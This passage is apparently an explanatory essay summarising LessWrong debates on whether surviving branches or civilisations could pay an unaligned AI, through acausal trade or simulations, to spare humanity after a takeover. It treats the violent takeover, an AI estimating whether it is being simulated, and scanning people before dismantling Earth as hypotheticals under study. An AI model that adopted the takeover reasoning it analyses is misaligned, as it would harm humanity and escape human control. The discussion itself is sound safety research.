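Without the simulations, the proposal is that surviving branches of humanity compensate AIs in other branches for sparing the people there. The compensation has to cover more than the loss of one planet. An AI that must keep the Earth habitable may take longer to build its first factories and spaceships, and the expansion of the universe carries some galaxies out of reach every year. Matolcsi cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. He put the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million after allowing for expanding alien civilisations that might reach some galaxies first. The loss could be smaller if the AI needs time to think anyway,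 or can build its factories on Mars.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, thought this left out the risk that another hostile AI or some other disaster would stop the first AI while it waited. Matolcsi agreed that a takeover could be very violent, but saw no reason for an AI that had already won to hunt down everyone in Argentina.

### Seventy-five coin tosses

Soares's first objection was about how much the survivors could offer in trade. If humanity's survival had required 75 quantum events, each with even odds, to all go the right way, each event would halve the weight of the surviving branches, meaning their share of the total quantum probability. Their weight would then be 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³.

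A maximiser that cares about all branches will discount paperclips in the surviving ones by this factor. Even if the survivors gave it everything they owned, the gift would be worth only 3 × 10⁻²³ of a universe, or fewer than thirty stars at Soares's own estimate of a star's share. The number of events needed to bring the gift's value below one star is therefore closer to 80 than to 75, but this makes little difference to his argument.

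More generally, if *w* is the weight of the surviving branches relative to the doomed ones, and *c* is the share of its universe that an AI loses by sparing people, the survivors must offer at least *c*/*w* of their own universe. In the table, *c* is 10⁻²⁴ for a star and 10⁻⁸, Matolcsi's upper estimate, for a year's delay.

| Relative weight of surviving branches | Share needed to buy a star | Share needed to buy a year's delay |
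|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 10⁻²³ | One ten-millionth |
| One in a million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1% |
| One in a billion | 10⁻¹⁵ | Ten times everything they have |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | About 4% | Hundreds of trillions of times everything they have |

If surviving branches have a tenth of the weight, saving people in the doomed branches takes a negligible share of the survivors' resources. If they have only a billionth, the survivors could still trade for a star in each doomed branch, but not for a year's delay. The dispute is therefore largely about how much weight the surviving branches have.

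Soares warned that giving humanity a 20 per cent chance of survival doesn't mean believing that it survives in 20 per cent of branches. The estimate may reflect uncertainty about how hard it is to build a friendly AI, and if that is too hard for people like us, humanity fails in nearly all branches. Similarly, he argued, someone might give better than one-in-a-billion odds that something can travel faster than light without believing that one photon in every billion does.

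Matolcsi replied that history seems too chaotic for such extreme numbers. A war over Taiwan, for example, could halt the production of computer chips and give researchers more time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used Soares's own career as an example. He supposed that Soares's work lowers the risk of an AI takeover by just one part in ten billion. Soares's birth depended on small quantum events about 35 years earlier, so chance alone could change the risk by that much, which is almost four trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵. Quantum events in the last ten years might at least have spared him a week's illness, and by the same reasoning, the extra week of work would lower the risk by about one part in ten trillion.

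Greenblatt admitted that this was rough. It also has a gap, because it averages over close calls, where one person's work could matter, and hopeless cases, where it couldn't. An AI that has just taken over may be able to tell that its own world was a hopeless case. Soares made a similar distinction when he said that his work is worth doing because of the worlds where his choices matter.

He also explained that 2⁻⁷⁵ was his threshold for being able to buy a star, and that he had never meant it as an estimate of humanity's chances. He thought 75 lucky events starting fifty years ago would very probably be enough to save a doomed Earth, because they could change who was born. If the events started in 2024, his best guess was that it would take more, though he hadn't thought about it in detail. When the branches split earlier, more of them survive, but their inhabitants are less like the people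 who died and have many more doomed populations to choose from.

James Faville offered another solution, which depends on when the AI evaluates the bargain. The difficulty of building a friendly AI is partly a mathematical fact, like a digit of π. In a counterfactual mugging that depends on such a digit, some updateless agents would pay even after calculating it. If an AI treats the difficulty of alignment in the same way, it should use the probability of a friendly AI from before anyone knew how hard alignment was. With a prior chance of 15 per cent, the survivors could trade less than a ten-millionth of their universe for a year's delay. But this requires a theory of which mathematical facts an agent should disregard, and Soares pointed out that nobody has a good one.

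### Insurance between civilisations

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt also argued that humanity needn't rely on its own surviving branches. He imagined three intelligent species on different planets, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of losing control to an AI. Each would give as much as a thousandth of its future resources to avoid dying out. If they agree that any winners will give the losers' AIs resources in return for sparing them, a species dies out only if all three lose, so its chance of survival rises from 50 to 87.5 per cent.

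That figure holds only if the three outcomes are independent. If a single fact about the difficulty of alignment decides all three, they succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 50 per cent. Soares thought that failures across a real pool would be very highly correlated, and that competent civilisations would refuse to join one with humanity, much as people would refuse to share health insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a throat tumour. A civilisation might still help humanity out of charity.

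Greenblatt answered that people would happily have joined the pool at the age of ten, before anyone had started smoking, and that a civilisation that doesn't yet know how competent it is has the same reason to join. Soares replied that an offer is suspicious if it lapses when one thinks about it too hard, and that a competent civilisation would probably notice better uses for its insurance budget, such as deals with an AI that some rebels on its own planet might release.

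Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines the same problem of timing in ordinary agreements between people and states. In its example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining control of 10,000 units of resources and leaving the other with one. If both care about the order of magnitude of what they get, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, so both would much prefer an agreement to take 5,000 each. But once one side is more than about 92 per cent likely to win, it will refuse the even split that both would have welcomed earlier, just as the best members of Greenblatt's pool leave once they learn that they are safe.

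Unlike the civilisations, the two states can inspect each other's facilities and grow at matching rates, so that neither ever gets the chance to seize everything. Even so, according to the paper, a power-sharing agreement would be very hard to enforce. An acausal insurance pool has no inspections, and its members have to honour the terms after learning that they have won.

Greenblatt thought a pool could still work among civilisations that look about as competent as ours. He expected more than one in a thousand of them to survive even if alignment turned out to be quite hard. If one in a thousand did, and each gave a millionth of its universe, the pool could offer a billionth of a universe for each doomed member. That is an enormous number of stars, but it would cover only a tenth of a year's delay under Matolcsi's upper estimate. If each survivor gave a thousandth, the pool could cover a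 hundred years. Soares didn't dispute that such offers might be above zero, but he doubted that they would influence an AI much compared with offers from everyone else.

### Finding the right AI to pay

Survivors also have to give the hostile AI something it wants. One reader supposed that it takes 100 bits to describe an AI's goals, which allows about 10³⁰ kinds of AI, too many to give ten planets each. Matolcsi answered that the survivors in each branch would use a quantum event to pick one kind at random and give the planets to it. A defender of Nelson's proposal had also suggested random sampling in 2010.

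Soares objected that the survivors can sample only from AIs that seem plausible to them, not from those that really arose. He compared the problem to a box of gas that was once squeezed into a corner. It is easy to describe arrangements of particles that look right today, but almost none of them would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, most of the doomed civilisations that survivors imagine might exist in hardly any real branches.

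Suppose that one in a billion branches survives, and that the survivors spread the resources they offer over 2⁵⁰ times too many possibilities. Even if the survivors give away everything, each real AI gets only about 9 × 10⁻²⁵ of a universe, which is slightly less than a star. Soares thought the factor could easily be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rather than 2⁵⁰.

Matolcsi replied that the AI is just as ignorant. If evolved life wins in half the branches and then runs two simulations of an AI takeover in each, there are two simulated AIs for every real one that takes over, so a young AI should put its chance of being simulated at two thirds. It then learns the strength of gravity, the number of eyes its makers have and the name of the person who built it. If it can't tell which of these details are typical of real worlds, they shouldn't change its estimate. The survivors' simulations don't have to match any real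 AI, as long as a real AI can't tell that it isn't in one.

Matolcsi and Soares were making no progress in public, so Matolcsi proposed a bet on whose side a panel of judges would take. While they were privately working out what the judges would read, Soares changed his mind and withdrew the objection. Matolcsi thought having to write for judges had made the conversation much more productive. Another reader still thought the original objection was right, because an ideal reasoner in a real branch should be able to rule out most of the invented worlds.

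Soares's concession was limited, as he still thought the arrangement amounted to "sale to local aliens". Aliens could reveal themselves, buy the AI's makers for one star and give them a second star to live on, instead of hiding behind a simulation and paying the AI two stars if it gave its makers one. The AI might have stored scans of human brains to sell to such buyers. Such a sale would be ordinary trade, because the two sides would meet. Seeing it as a sale also makes it easier to ask why the aliens are buying. Some might be honouring an insurance agreement or acting out of kindness, but others might want humans for purposes that humans wouldn't like. Soares accepted that buyers obliged to pay might be a real share of the total, but expected the result to be strange rather than pleasant.

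Even if such a trade succeeded, people might not survive in the ordinary sense. Greenblatt thought trade could keep people alive by giving the AI a reason not to kill them. Habryka thought an AI would more likely scan people, take the Earth apart and perhaps revive them later. He objected to telling the public that AI might leave them alone, when it would still destroy humanity's control over its future. Greenblatt agreed that this loss would be terrible, but didn't think it accurate to say that everyone would die.

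### Would the survivors pay?

Matolcsi offered to put much of his future wealth into the scheme. Like Nelson, he saw that he might no longer want to pay a million years later, when his friends were safe, so he wanted to commit in 2024. Buck Shlegeris advised him to promise only that he would think carefully about the idea later, because acausal trade could be dangerous.

Dai doubted that a commitment was possible, since nothing anyone does today could bind such a distant successor. He compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought the adult might well keep the promise if it covered only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai answered that a small fraction would matter more to people who value every extra galaxy equally. Asked how this fitted with updateless decision theory, which also has agents act on policies they would have chosen earlier, Dai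 said he no longer fully endorsed the theory. It still seemed better to him than any other specific approach, but it had many open problems.

The AI doesn't need to be certain that the survivors will keep their word. If it thinks there is only an even chance that they will, an offer of ten planets is worth five, which is still more than the one it gives up. A 50 per cent chance of default reduces the offer's value far less than a factor of 2⁻⁷⁵ would.

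Some survivors might refuse to trade on principle. If the value of a universe is proportional to the resources that people use well, giving up ten planets to save one is a loss. Soares suspected that one large universe is worth more than twice as much as two small ones, which would make the trade even worse. Matolcsi replied that only a small minority would have to disagree with this reasoning. He also thought that people who warn parents that AI will kill their children should admit it if they wouldn't spend a billionth of the universe to prevent it.

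Habryka instead concluded, like Nesov, that trade was no reason to try less hard to build a friendly AI, because it would multiply whatever success humanity had. Matolcsi largely agreed. He and Habryka disagreed much more about what to expect if that effort failed than about what to do beforehand.

### Simulations as a source of information

Matolcsi's plan assumes that a young AI would think first of simulators who want humans to live. Tom Davidson suggests another reason to simulate Earth in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*. He points out that our period comes just before civilisation can make lasting deals. Simulating it would reveal who ends up with power, what they value and whether they are willing to trade. Even someone who simulated Earth for entertainment could sell this information to neighbours who wanted to trade with distant civilisations.

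One reply was that people produce useful information far more often than they sell it. Another was that selling it to a neighbour is ordinary trade, whatever the neighbour does with it. A more basic objection was that nobody has a decision theory reliable enough to show that acausal trade happens. Davidson answered that acausal trade requires only that some powerful agents follow EDT or UDT, and that even agents who follow causal decision theory can trade through simulations. He said he wasn't very sure.

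The same critic warned of free-riding. A civilisation can't simulate all the others, so it might study a sample and base its gifts on the average. Any one civilisation could then take the benefits and give nothing, and if many did so, trade might collapse. Davidson replied that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each will be simulated a million times on average. The simulators could reward only those they see rewarding others, which would remove the advantage of giving nothing. He left open whether civilisations could reach such an arrangement without contact.

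Davidson's simulators give a hostile AI less reason to spare humans than Matolcsi's do. They want to know what the AI values and whether it keeps bargains, so sparing humans would impress them only if they expected someone to be offering the AI something in return.
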